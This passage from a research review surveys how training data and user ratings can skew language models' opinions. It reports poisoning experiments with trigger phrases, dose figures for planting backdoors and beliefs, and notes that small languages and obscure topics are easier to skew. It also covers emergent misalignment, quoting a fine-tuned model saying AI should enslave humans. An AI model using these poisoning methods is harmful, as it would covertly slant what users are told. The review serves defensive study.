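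Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuning GPT-4.1 with putting five of the training examples in its prompt. The prompt shifted the model's answers in the same direction, but much less. Fine-tuning used up to 200 examples, so part of the gap may come from the number of examples. Someone who wanted to influence many users would also need to include the prompt in each conversation, whereas fine-tuning affects every conversation with that copy of the model.

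### How ratings change the answers

The common form of preference learning turns raters' choices into a score for each answer. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the score and trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. For each pair it calculates

margin = β × [log(P_new(chosen) / P_old(chosen)) − log(P_new(rejected) / P_old(rejected))]

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^−margin)),

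where P_old is the probability the model gave to an answer before this stage and P_new is the current one. At the start the two are equal, so the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The loss falls only if the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. If the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one grow tenfold and β is 0.1, the margin is 0.23 and the loss is still 0.58, so training keeps pushing in the same direction.

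*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) notes that a model can give a high probability to both answers in a pair. Training on an example answer only makes that answer more likely, while training on the pair also teaches the model which answer to prefer.

If both answers support the tax cut and the rater picks the clearer one, the model mainly learns clarity from the pair. Bhatia and colleagues found that in two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the chosen and rejected answers tended to take similar positions and to differ in length, tone or style. Training on these datasets mostly left the models with the positions they had learned from the example answers. There were exceptions, such as one algorithm that raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 percentage points.

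The researchers then built a dataset of 9,453 questions, each with two answers that took opposite sides. When the chosen answers supported immigration, DPO increased the small Llama model's supportive answers by 53 points. When the chosen answers opposed it, the model moved only part of the way. On the same ratings, the older method, which uses a separate score, changed the supportive share by at most two points in either direction. The researchers attribute this to the penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

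### Praise for a named company or group

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small number of skewed preference pairs could make a model speak well or badly of a particular target. The six targets were Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Shell, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Antifa. Testing each target with two sentiments and two datasets gave 24 cases. Skewed pairs made up 1% of one preference dataset and about 5% of the other. The researchers also added some of the slanted replies to the example answers.

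In this experiment, the model wrote 32 answers to each question, a scoring model trained on the ratings picked the best one, and the researchers trained the model on the chosen answers. They repeated this three times. The procedure can turn a rare answer into a common one. If 5% of a model's answers praise Shell, the chance that at least one of 32 will praise it is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%. If the scoring model always scores answers that praise Shell highest, roughly 81% of the chosen answers will praise it.

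The researchers counted the skewed data as successful if the wanted mentions increased from round to round and reached at least 10% of answers, which happened in 18 of the 24 cases. In 10 of the 12 cases meant to produce positive sentiment, the final model praised the target in at least 95% of its answers, even when the question had nothing to do with the target. Negative sentiment was harder to produce, and in five cases it appeared in at most 3% of answers.

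The skew in the scoring model was harder to notice than it would be in a model that praised Coca-Cola in reply to every question. The scoring model's accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%, the same as without the skewed data, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the skew.

Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest using separate sources for the example answers and the ratings. When they had a clean scoring model choose among the skewed model's answers, it picked few that mentioned the target until most of the answers did. They didn't retrain the model on those choices, so it's uncertain how well the defence would work over several rounds. They also skewed only one model, an older one with 11 billion weights.

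Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models in *POISONBENCH*. They altered 3% of the preference pairs so that, after a trigger phrase, the chosen answer mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The trigger's effect varied widely between models. Averaged over the four subjects, mentions rose by less than one percentage point in Yi 1.5 9B and by 82 points in Qwen 1.5 14B. Without the trigger, the rate of mentions in most models differed by less than two points from that in models trained on unaltered data.

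Larger models weren't reliably more resistant. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model. In the Yi family, the larger model was more resistant.

The effect also grew quickly with the dose. Each additional percentage point of altered pairs made Llama 3 8B mention Tesla about four times as often. Such growth can't continue for long. For Trump, the fitted formula predicts mentions in 189% of answers at a dose of 3%, while the measured increase was 86 points.

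The most affected models also became less useful after the trigger. GPT-4o mini judged the clean Qwen 1.5 14B's answers more helpful than the dataset's own answers 58% of the time, but after the training on Trump, it judged the model's answers more helpful only 26% of the time.

Fu and colleagues counted how often a name or subject appeared in a model's answers. An answer that mentions immigration may argue for it, against it or neither, so their results show how easily ratings can change what a model brings up. The opposed pairs in *Value Drifts* are better evidence on whether ratings can change the side a model takes.

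### Ratings from ordinary users

Some developers also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give a chatbot's replies. Users can't edit those replies, and a single user's ratings are a tiny part of the total. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that someone with no access beyond prompts and ratings could still insert claims into a model. After the next round of training, those claims can appear in answers to all users.

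The researchers first invented two things, one of them an African jungle animal called a "wag". A simulated attacker supplied 10% of the 2,000 ratings. The model then preferred the invented facts to ordinary answers on 51% to 65% of test questions, depending on the method, up from 5%. When the researchers could also write the rated replies, the figure was 97%.

The next experiment used false financial news, such as a report that the S&P 500 had fallen 9% in a day. When mixed with 2,000 ordinary ratings, 1,000 skewed ones raised the model's preference for the false reports from 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, it rose from 32% to 73%. The model's score on a short exam covering many subjects, used to measure general ability, stayed at around 60% throughout.

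The ordinary ratings may have diluted the skewed ones less than real ratings would. They came from a dataset the model had already trained on, so they added little, and they concerned unrelated subjects, whereas real users might vote against a false report about the stock market. The test also compared the probabilities the model assigned to two statements, so the model might not produce the false one unprompted in conversation.

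Hilel and colleagues tested one model with seven billion weights and one training algorithm, and they acknowledge that companies may already filter out suspicious ratings. User feedback can also skew a model without an attacker. In 2025, OpenAI disclosed that training on such feedback had made a version of GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. A sycophantic model tends to agree with whoever is asking, so it has no fixed lean.

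*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when fixed rules score the answers, for example by checking the solution to a maths problem, there are no preferences for an attacker to alter. Developers can't easily score answers about tax cuts this way, because no rule can check which side is right. They can write rules about balance or tone, but a person or another model usually has to judge whether an answer follows them.

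## How a narrow slant spreads to other topics

Chen and colleagues found that training a model on partisan answers about one topic usually shifted its answers on other topics too. The training answers openly took sides on political questions such as gun control. Graham and colleagues tested whether a slant also spreads when the training answers are dry, factually defensible and do not mention parties or politicians.

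### Two hundred answers about economics

The main experiment used 200 technical questions, such as what determines the best tax base. Anthropic's Claude wrote three answers to each question in academic prose. The first stressed the costs of government intervention, the second stressed market failures and inequality, and the third was a balanced textbook answer. The researchers checked that the answers were defensible and on topic, and the data passed OpenAI's moderation screening. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each of the three sets of answers.

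Next they asked the copies open questions in ten other areas, including criminal justice, medicine, relationships and history before 1900. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). A negative shift means a move to the right, the reverse of Chen's scale. Chen's scale is also twice as long, so a shift of 0.2 here is proportionally the same as a shift of 0.4 there.

The unaltered GPT-4.1 averaged about 0.58. Training on right-leaning economics lowered that average by 0.186, and training on left-leaning economics raised it by 0.168. Both trained copies moved in the expected direction in all ten areas. The right-leaning copy moved most on criminal justice (−0.32) and least on cultural taste (−0.13). Even answers about food and drink shifted, by −0.11 in the right-leaning copy and +0.14 in the left-leaning one.

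As a negative control, the researchers asked 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Their scores moved by only −0.02 and +0.05, so fine-tuning alone doesn't push every answer to one side.

The same thing happened with other training sets. The last two columns of the table give scores from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 on a separate test of extreme views.

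| Training answers | Number | Mean shift | Extreme right-wing views | Extreme left-wing views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered GPT-4.1) | – | – | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.19 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.17 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Economics, balanced | 200 | −0.05 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Business advice, right-leaning | 62 | −0.14 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Business advice, left-leaning | 62 | +0.13 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
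| Workplace advice | 50 | +0.15 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Music, prefers country | 100 | −0.22 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Music, prefers pop, indie and hip-hop | 100 | +0.15 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

(The mean shifts for balanced economics and music come from the paper's more detailed results, which put the two main economics shifts at about 0.20 each.)

The business and workplace sets are closest to what a company might use. The business answers covered topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts, and they produced 73% of the right-leaning economics shift and 78% of the left-leaning one. The workplace answers read like advice from a consultant who cares a lot about equity. One of them warns that a full return to the office burdens carers and disabled staff. Fifty such answers produced 90% of the left-leaning economics shift.

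The music answers never mention politics, but they express values. One recommends Johnny Cash for children and praises "lyrics that aren't filthy". Six models from six companies sorted the unlabeled music answers, and the unlabeled options of a later multiple-choice test, into left and right. Their choices matched the researchers' 92% of the time. This shows how common the association between country music and conservatism is in the text models learn from, not how well musical taste predicts anyone's politics.

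Graham and colleagues trained only one copy on each set. Their error margins cover variation between questions but not between training runs, so small differences between rows of the table may be due to chance.

### Why "balanced" answers moved the model

Training on the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right by 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with the original model. Their figures also suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the original model was left of centre and this training moved it towards the middle.

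Across the ten areas, the balanced copy's scores moved about two thirds of the way from the unaltered model's scores to 0.5, and never passed 0.5. The score fell by 0.11 on criminal justice, where the unaltered model scored 0.65, and by 0.02 on cultural taste, where it scored 0.54. The score hardly changed on everyday subjects, where the unaltered model already scored about 0.5.

The balanced copy is therefore a useful second baseline, because it had the same questions, academic prose and amount of training. In the more detailed results, the right-leaning answers shifted the model by about 0.15 relative to this baseline, and the left-leaning ones by about 0.25.

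### Extreme answers

To test for extreme views, Graham and colleagues wrote 85 prompts meant to draw out right-wing extremism and 85 meant to draw out left-wing extremism. Some of the answers were extreme. A copy trained on right-leaning economics attributed most of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white Americans to genes, a claim the unaltered model dismissed. The left-leaning copy argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it.

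The slant of the training data explains only part of this. The balanced copy scored 0.28 on the right-wing prompts, the same as the right-leaning copy, and the right-leaning copy also became more extreme on the left-wing prompts. In a repeat of the right-wing test with more answers per prompt, the unaltered model scored 0.14, the balanced copy 0.29 and the right-leaning copy 0.40, so more than half of the right-leaning copy's rise also occurred without any deliberate slant.

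The academic tone may be one cause, because a model that has learned to answer everything like a textbook may treat a racist premise as another research question. When the researchers rewrote the right-leaning answers in a chatbot's ordinary tone, the copy trained on them scored only 0.14 on the left-wing prompts, close to the unaltered model, but it still scored 0.29 on the right-wing prompts.

Academic tone can't explain the country music result, since those answers were short and conversational. The copy trained on them scored 0.65 on the right-wing prompts and repeated antisemitic claims about Jewish power. It may also have learned to be blunt, because the answers state opinions without hedging. But the hip-hop answers are just as blunt, and the copy trained on them scored 0.28 on the same prompts.

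### Food safety and the tone of wellness

To see whether the effect is limited to politics, the researchers also used 100 questions about food safety. One set of answers was scientific, another was accurate but had the tone of a wellness magazine, and a third was openly false. This time the judge scored answers from 0 (rigorous) to 1 (credulous).

Training on accurate answers written in a wellness tone raised the model's credulity score by 0.48 on health and 0.24 on science. It also shifted its scores on questions about hobbies and games by 0.27. The judge was scoring style, so much of this shift may only mean that the model kept the tone it had learned.

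A second test examined the substance of the models' answers. In 40 prompts, users described dangerous beliefs or plans, such as giving up insulin because they thought blocked chakras cause diabetes. The unaltered model scored 0.74 for pushing back, where 1 is firm correction. The wellness-tone copy scored 0.58, and the copy trained on false answers scored 0.10. The right-leaning business copy scored 0.51, although its training data had nothing to do with health.

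### Checks with other judges, tests and models

GPT-4.1 had judged copies of itself, so Graham and colleagues rescored the economics answers with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The shifts measured with these judges correlated with the original ones at 0.98 to 0.99, but their sizes differed. The two main shifts were −0.14 and +0.24 with GPT-4o as the judge, and −0.21 and +0.15 with Claude. The direction of the spread is therefore well established, but it is unclear which side spreads further.

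Another test had 159 questions, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. The model replied with a letter, so no judge was needed. The unaltered model chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, compared with 86% for the left-leaning copy, 59% for the balanced copy and 42% for the right-leaning copy.

Those figures average over both orders of the options. The researchers originally always listed the right-leaning answer first, which made the right-leaning copy's shift look like 38 percentage points instead of 27. Fine-tuning had strengthened that copy's tendency to pick whichever option came first, and its usual choice changed on 40% of the questions when the order changed.

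The shift also appeared in answers to the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches people to parties by their views on 38 policy statements. The unaltered model's answers matched the Greens most closely, at 86%. The answers from the copy trained on country-music answers most closely matched the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament, at 89%. The copy trained on right-leaning economics answers still matched the Greens most closely, but only at 75%.

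Claude wrote all of the training sets discussed so far. When Graham and colleagues instead used questions and answers published by think tanks, the shifts were −0.07 for right-leaning organisations and +0.11 for left-leaning ones, so the effect probably doesn't depend on machine-written text. The think-tank material is a weaker test of spread, though, because it was openly political and some of the test questions overlapped with its subjects.

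The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model from Google. Training on right-leaning economics answers moved it by −0.04, and training on left-leaning ones moved it by +0.09. Balanced answers moved it by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning answers did, so the judge's scores are no evidence that the right-leaning slant itself spread. The multiple-choice test does provide some evidence, because Gemma chose the left-leaning answer 39% of the time before training, 32% after training on balanced answers and 21% after training on right-leaning ones.

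The training left general ability mostly intact. The unaltered GPT-4.1 scored 94.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and all but one of the trained copies scored within one percentage point of that. The copy trained on false food-safety answers scored 16.2 points below the unaltered model. A developer who tested only mathematics would therefore have found nothing wrong with the politically slanted copies.

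### What five examples in a prompt can predict

Fine-tuning a model to find out how far a dataset's slant will spread takes time and money. Graham and colleagues suggest their five-example prompts as a cheaper preview. They instructed the model in the prompt to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics, which strongly encouraged it to generalise.

On new economics questions, putting examples in the prompt gave a good preview of fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples in the prompt moved the answers by −0.21, compared with −0.26 after fine-tuning. On the ten other areas, left-leaning examples in the prompt moved the answers by about 0.15, compared with 0.20 after fine-tuning. But right-leaning examples in the prompt moved them by only about −0.01, compared with −0.20 after fine-tuning, and moved the criminal justice answers slightly to the left.

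Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the model's post-training habits of hedging, staying balanced and refusing to endorse offensive claims. A prompt leaves those weights unchanged, so the habits still compete with the five examples. GPT-4.1 also leans left by default, which may be why left-leaning examples carried over easily while right-leaning ones didn't.

If the preview's five examples shift the model's answers on a topic, fine-tuning will probably shift them further, but it may also shift answers that the examples left unchanged.

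Graham and colleagues also tried the method on two datasets from other researchers. Fine-tuning on the first taught GPT-4.1 to say that it is conscious and changed its stated opinions on 20 related matters. Ten examples in a prompt produced those opinions 27% of the time on average, close to the 32% after fine-tuning. But the rates differed widely on some opinions. The fine-tuned model said it wanted more power 51% of the time, compared with 87% for the prompted model. The second dataset consisted of code with security flaws, and there the examples did not predict the effects of fine-tuning.

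### Inferring what kind of person would write this

That code dataset comes from research on emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour that appears far outside the subject of a model's training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with replies that contained a security flaw and no comment. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time. One answer was that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers to these questions, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after the same training.

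Two of the control experiments suggest a cause. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The replies were identical whether or not the user had asked for flawed code, so the difference must lie in what they implied about the writer. A writer who slips a flaw into a stranger's program is careless or malicious, but is being helpful if the user requested it.

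This supports the idea that a model infers what kind of person would write its training answers and then answers other questions as that person would. Pretraining has already taught it which opinions tend to go together. Suppose a conservative is twice as likely as a progressive to write any one of the right-leaning economics answers. If the answers are independent, ten of them multiply the odds that the writer is a conservative by 2^10, or 1,024. A model that becomes good at predicting the answers may end up behaving as though it had done this calculation, even though training doesn't carry it out.

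Evidence from inside the network supports the same conclusion. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of patterns, called features. They looked for features that became more active after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice. The most influential one represented what they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that had been rewarded for bad advice.

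Such characters seem to come from pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found stories about villains and domination.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 99% of the misaligned models' answers were coherent, up from 67% in earlier work, so the models were not simply broken.

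It's less certain that the same explanation holds for politics. Graham and colleagues relied on reading GPT-4.1's answers and didn't examine its internals. The copy they trained on right-leaning economics accepted racial claims in academic language but resisted conspiracy theories. A copy trained on a snobbish preference for classical music gave conservative answers about transgender people and left-leaning ones about the environment. A certain kind of professor might hold that mixture of views, but the researchers described this professor after seeing the answers, and one can imagine a person to fit almost any mixture.

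The failed preview is also hard to reconcile with this explanation. By the arithmetic above, five right-leaning examples should multiply the odds of a conservative writer by 32, yet they barely changed the answers on other topics. Perhaps the model did pick up the persona, but its post-training kept it from showing in the answers.

A direct test, based on Betley's control, would be to add a request for a free-market view to each economics question and leave the answers unchanged. If the slant spreads because of what the answers imply about the writer, the spread should then mostly disappear.

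### The sports-team experiment

A better explanation would predict the direction of the spread before anyone trains the model. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, describes an earlier success of this kind, in which a model trained to use 19th-century bird names began to act as though it lived in the 19th century. Terry then tried something similar with politics, training one copy of Qwen 2.5 32B on 99 examples in which its favourite team came from the American South, and another on 98 examples with teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first copy to become more conservative and the second more liberal.

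Both trained copies changed, but in much the same way. On nine political questions with answers from 0 to 9, both gave answers more favorable to gun rights and to abortion than the original model did. The original model had put at least 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, whereas the copies spread theirs widely. When Terry asked the copies to explain their more unusual answers, some replies contradicted the number the copy had given and others were nonsense.

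Terry suggests that the copies may have become incoherent, or may have learned to state opinions of any kind, which the original model usually denied having. A third copy trained on randomly chosen teams would have helped distinguish these possibilities from an effect of the regions.

The results may differ from those of the music experiment because the music answers reveal more about a person's outlook. Many of them include reasons that express values. A team's name suggests only where a fan might live, and plenty of progressives in Georgia support the local team. If this is right, a slant spreads when the training answers contain signs of an outlook, and a statistical association with a region isn't enough. The two experiments also used different models and training settings, which could explain the difference instead.

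### Overlapping features

Another explanation doesn't need an imagined writer. A network represents far more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions it uses for different concepts overlap. If training pushes the network's activity by an amount *a* along the direction for one concept, the activity along another concept's direction changes by

*a* × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two directions. Suppose the directions for free markets and for harsh sentencing have a cosine of 0.3. Strengthening the first by 2 units then strengthens the second by 0.6, although no training example mentioned prisons.

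Overlap between features would shift a model consistently toward one political side only if the features for that side's views tended to overlap with each other. Otherwise, the side effects would have no consistent political direction. Such a pattern is plausible because writers who argue for low taxes also argue for long prison sentences more often than chance would predict, and Graham and colleagues cite research in which such correlations determine which features interfere with each other.

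One of Graham's odder results fits overlap better than persona. The researchers asked 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. The unaltered model chose options like "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" 47% of the time. The copies trained on right-leaning economics did so about 54% of the time, and those trained on left-leaning economics about 41%. Conservatives don't turn right more often at forks, so a model that was imitating one would have no reason to. Overlap between the political and the physical sense of "right" explains it easily. (Choices between east and west didn't change.)

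Work on emergent misalignment gives some direct support. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) measured how narrow fine-tuning changed a network's activity on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, and found moderate to high overlap between the two sets of changes. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* gives a reason why training would produce misbehaviour that spreads across subjects. A model can learn to misbehave on one subject only, but the general version of the behaviour is more stable and efficient.

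The two explanations may describe the same process at different levels, since a persona could be one of the features that overlap with many others. Neither explanation yet lets anyone calculate, from a dataset and a model, on which topics the model's views will shift and by how much.

### Political neurons

The most specific proposal concerns individual neurons, the small units that make up a network. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, took Chen's partisan answers and trained left-leaning and right-leaning copies of four small open models on each of six topics. For each neuron they calculated how much its activity differed between the two copies:

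score = √(sum of (activity in right copy − activity in left copy)² / number of tokens).

The researchers selected the highest-scoring neurons for each topic, about 5% of the total. Most of these, about 4.35% of all neurons, were selected for every topic, and the researchers call them general political neurons. The remaining 0.65% or so were specific to a topic.

The researchers then ran the unaltered model while replacing the activity of selected neurons with activity recorded in a right-leaning copy. Replacing the general neurons moved answers to the right on all six topics, while replacing the neurons for one topic mainly moved answers on that topic. This is good evidence that a small part of the network can carry a slant from one subject to another.

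It's weaker evidence that these neurons are political, because the score doesn't adjust for how active a neuron usually is. Neurons whose activity varies a lot after any fine-tuning could therefore appear on every list. Training pairs of copies on a nonpolitical difference, such as formal versus informal answers, would show whether the same neurons appear again.

To limit the spread, Zhang, Yang and colleagues froze the general neurons so that fine-tuning couldn't change them, then repeated the training on right-leaning answers. They report that this reduced the spread by about 20%, but their tables show a larger relative reduction, between 33% and 40% across the four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the typical shift on the other topics fell from 0.63 to 0.42, a drop of about 0.21 points, or a third. Freezing randomly chosen neurons generally had little or no effect.

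So at least 60% of the spread happens some other way. In Llama 3.1 8B, freezing halved the spread from answers about crime but hardly changed the spread from answers about science. The method also shows which neurons are involved, but not why neurons that respond to arguments about crime affect answers about the economy. The persona and overlap explanations are attempts to answer that question.

### Limiting the spread

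A developer who can change only the training data can dilute it with ordinary examples. Graham and colleagues retrained their two economics copies after adding 200 ordinary questions and answers on subjects such as programming and everyday tasks, which left half of the data slanted. The left-leaning copy kept about half of its shift (+0.10) and still differed significantly from the original in all ten areas. The right-leaning copy kept very little (−0.02) and differed significantly only on the environment and science. The researchers think the right-leaning slant faded more because it ran against GPT-4.1's own lean.

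Mixing also reduced the right-leaning copy's score on the right-wing extreme prompts from 0.40 to 0.22, compared with 0.14 for the unaltered model. The researchers report that mixing didn't make the left-leaning copy less extreme, but they based this on the right-wing prompts, on which that copy was no more extreme than the unaltered model even without mixing. They didn't repeat the left-wing prompts, so the effect of mixing on left-wing extremism is unknown.

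Dilution seems to work better against emergent misalignment. According to Betley and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that the misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code. The type of filler may explain the difference. In Wang's mixtures, the correct answers contradicted the incorrect ones, whereas an answer about programming doesn't contradict an argument for lower taxes. Adding balanced economics answers might therefore work better than adding answers on unrelated topics.

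Developers can also repair a model after training. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned from training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 200 harmless examples, which removed the misalignment completely. They could easily measure success because the original model's behaviour was the obvious target. To correct a political slant, a developer first has to notice it and then decide which position to restore.

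A more exact method changes the training itself. Anna and Ed, in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects:

total loss = loss on the training examples + λ × change in behaviour on other subjects,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Their models learned to give bad medical advice but answered general questions normally, so a narrow lesson doesn't have to spread. The developer has to choose in advance which other subjects to protect, however, and someone who wants the slant to spread can simply leave the penalty out.

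## How much skew is enough

There is no single threshold for how much skewed data is enough. Training on fifty answers about office life shifted GPT-4.1's views to the left, while 52 million planted tokens about two companies had little lasting effect on a far smaller model after post-training. A behaviour that a rare trigger switches on seems to need a fixed number of samples, however much other text the model trains on. For a general change of view, the skewed samples' share matters more, because they compete with the other training data on the subject.

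### Behaviour tied to a trigger

Researchers used to state the amount of text needed to plant a trigger (a word or phrase that switches on an otherwise hidden behaviour) as a percentage of the training data. This made large models seem safer, because even a small percentage of a huge corpus is a lot of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the amount needed grows with the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. A standard run used about 20 tokens per weight, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger, and repeated every run three times.

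They counted the training as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average penalty per token, and it is high when text is hard to predict. Training with 100 documents failed, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

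In these runs the larger models also had more clean text, so the effects of model size and clean text could have cancelled out. The researchers therefore gave the two smaller models half or double the usual amount of text, and the number of skewed documents still determined the result. They found the same when they trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many skewed samples the model had trained on, even though the skewed share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. In fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

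All of these behaviours are narrow, and none is an opinion. Souly and colleagues also didn't post-train their pretrained models, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. Zhang and colleagues did post-train theirs, and their gibberish trigger survived at a dose of 0.001%, which was about a million tokens in their corpora and not far from Souly's 420,000. But all their models trained on the same amount of text, so we can't tell from their result whether the trigger needs a fixed number of poisoned tokens or a fixed share of the training data.

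### Why a broad view is different

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that 2,000 skewed samples in a fine-tuning set of 5,000 were as effective at producing a broad change of view as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, both 40% skewed. This comparison covers only one model and one subject, but there is a simple reason to expect the result.

In a simplified example, suppose a corpus has 10,000 clean documents on a topic, evenly split between two sides, and a model's answers follow the balance of the text. Adding 250 skewed documents gives the favoured side 5,250 out of 10,250, or 51.2%. If the same 250 documents instead concern a phrase found nowhere else, they make up 100% of the text on it.

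With *n* evenly split clean documents and *k* skewed ones, the favoured share is

(n/2 + k) / (n + k).

| Clean documents on the topic | Favoured share after 250 skewed ones | Skewed documents needed to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85.7% | 25 |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 250 |
| 10,000 | 51.2% | 2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 50.01% | 250,000 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the whole corpus, so adding a billion unrelated pages would change none of these figures. The effect depends on the skewed text's share of the text that bears on the question. A trigger is the extreme case, where the skewed text is the only text that does.

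If this is right, a view on a subject the corpus barely covers should also depend on the number of skewed samples. The experiment by Graf and colleagues allows a rough check, because a web corpus probably contains little text directly comparing Citroën with Renault. The larger models trained on proportionally more text, so a small model at one dose received nearly as many planted tokens as a model eleven times larger at a tenth of that dose.

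| Planted tokens (approximate) | Weights in the model | Share of training data | Shift before post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 points |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 points |

In both pairs, the shift follows the number of skewed tokens much more closely than their share of the training data. The match isn't exact across model sizes, and larger models may learn more from each token. Still, a preference between two car makers needs no trigger, so the amount of competing text is probably the useful distinction, with or without a trigger.

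Even unrelated data can weaken the shift a little. When Hilel and colleagues increased the number of ordinary ratings mixed with 1,000 skewed ones from 2,000 to 10,000, the shift fell from 58 points to 41, a modest loss given that the skewed share fell from 33% to 9%. In Graham and colleagues' experiment, however, adding an equal number of ordinary answers removed most of the shift to the right. Those answers may have reinforced the assistant's usual habits, including its politics.

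In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) directly varied the share of false text in the training data. They continued pretraining Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights only on true and false text about 52 facts. One false claim was that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck.

| False share of the added text | Questions answered with the false claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
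| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

(The abstract gives the "over 55%" figure for doses from 50% upwards, but the detailed results reach it only at 90%.)

The share of false answers rose with the share of false samples but stayed well below it, presumably because the models had already learned the right answers in their original pretraining. Some of the 5–9% may be ordinary mistakes. The total amount of text was fixed, so the number of false samples rose along with their share, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

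The averages also hide sudden changes. On a single fact, a model's preference often held steady for a long stretch of training and then flipped, so a developer who tested the model halfway through might find nothing wrong. When all the added text was false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps. The paper gives this as roughly 100,000 tokens, though its stated batch size would allow up to a million.

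### Obscure topics and small languages

The toy calculation suggests that skewing a model on tax cuts would take an enormous amount of text, while skewing it on a minor politician or a disputed village might take a few dozen documents. Skewing it in a language with little text would also take fewer documents. If only 1,000 documents in that language discuss the government, adding 250 could have the same effect as adding 2,500 in a language with 10,000 such documents.

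Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a critical mass of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and spoken mostly in one country. Their vaccine test gives some support to the last condition, since GPT-4o was more likely to give the local schedule in languages that few foreigners speak. Graf and colleagues also warn that planted text could saturate a small language more easily, but they tested only English.

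Churina's results complicate this. Every fact received the same treatment, yet the models changed their answers most on common, concrete facts and least on specialised ones. If only competing text mattered, answers about common facts should have been the hardest to change, because the original training data covers those facts so heavily.

One possible explanation is that the false answers to common questions were familiar words, such as "tiger" for the fastest animal, and a model may learn to substitute one familiar word for another more easily than to produce an unusual name or number. Another is that the models were already unsure of the specialised facts, which would leave less of a preference to reverse. Even if both explanations are right, the simple rule that views on obscure topics are always easy to shift does not hold. Testing the rule properly would require an experiment that varied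 the amount of clean text on each topic while keeping the claims equally plausible.

Training text in one language can also affect a model's answers in another. When Churina and colleagues trained models in English and asked the same questions in Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but their answers tended to become ambiguous instead of repeating the false claim. English text might likewise partly protect answers in a small language.

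All of this applies to people who can only add text. A censor or a developer can also delete competing documents. Deleting all 5,000 opposing documents from the toy corpus of 10,000 raises the favoured side's share to 100% without adding any.

### The doses side by side

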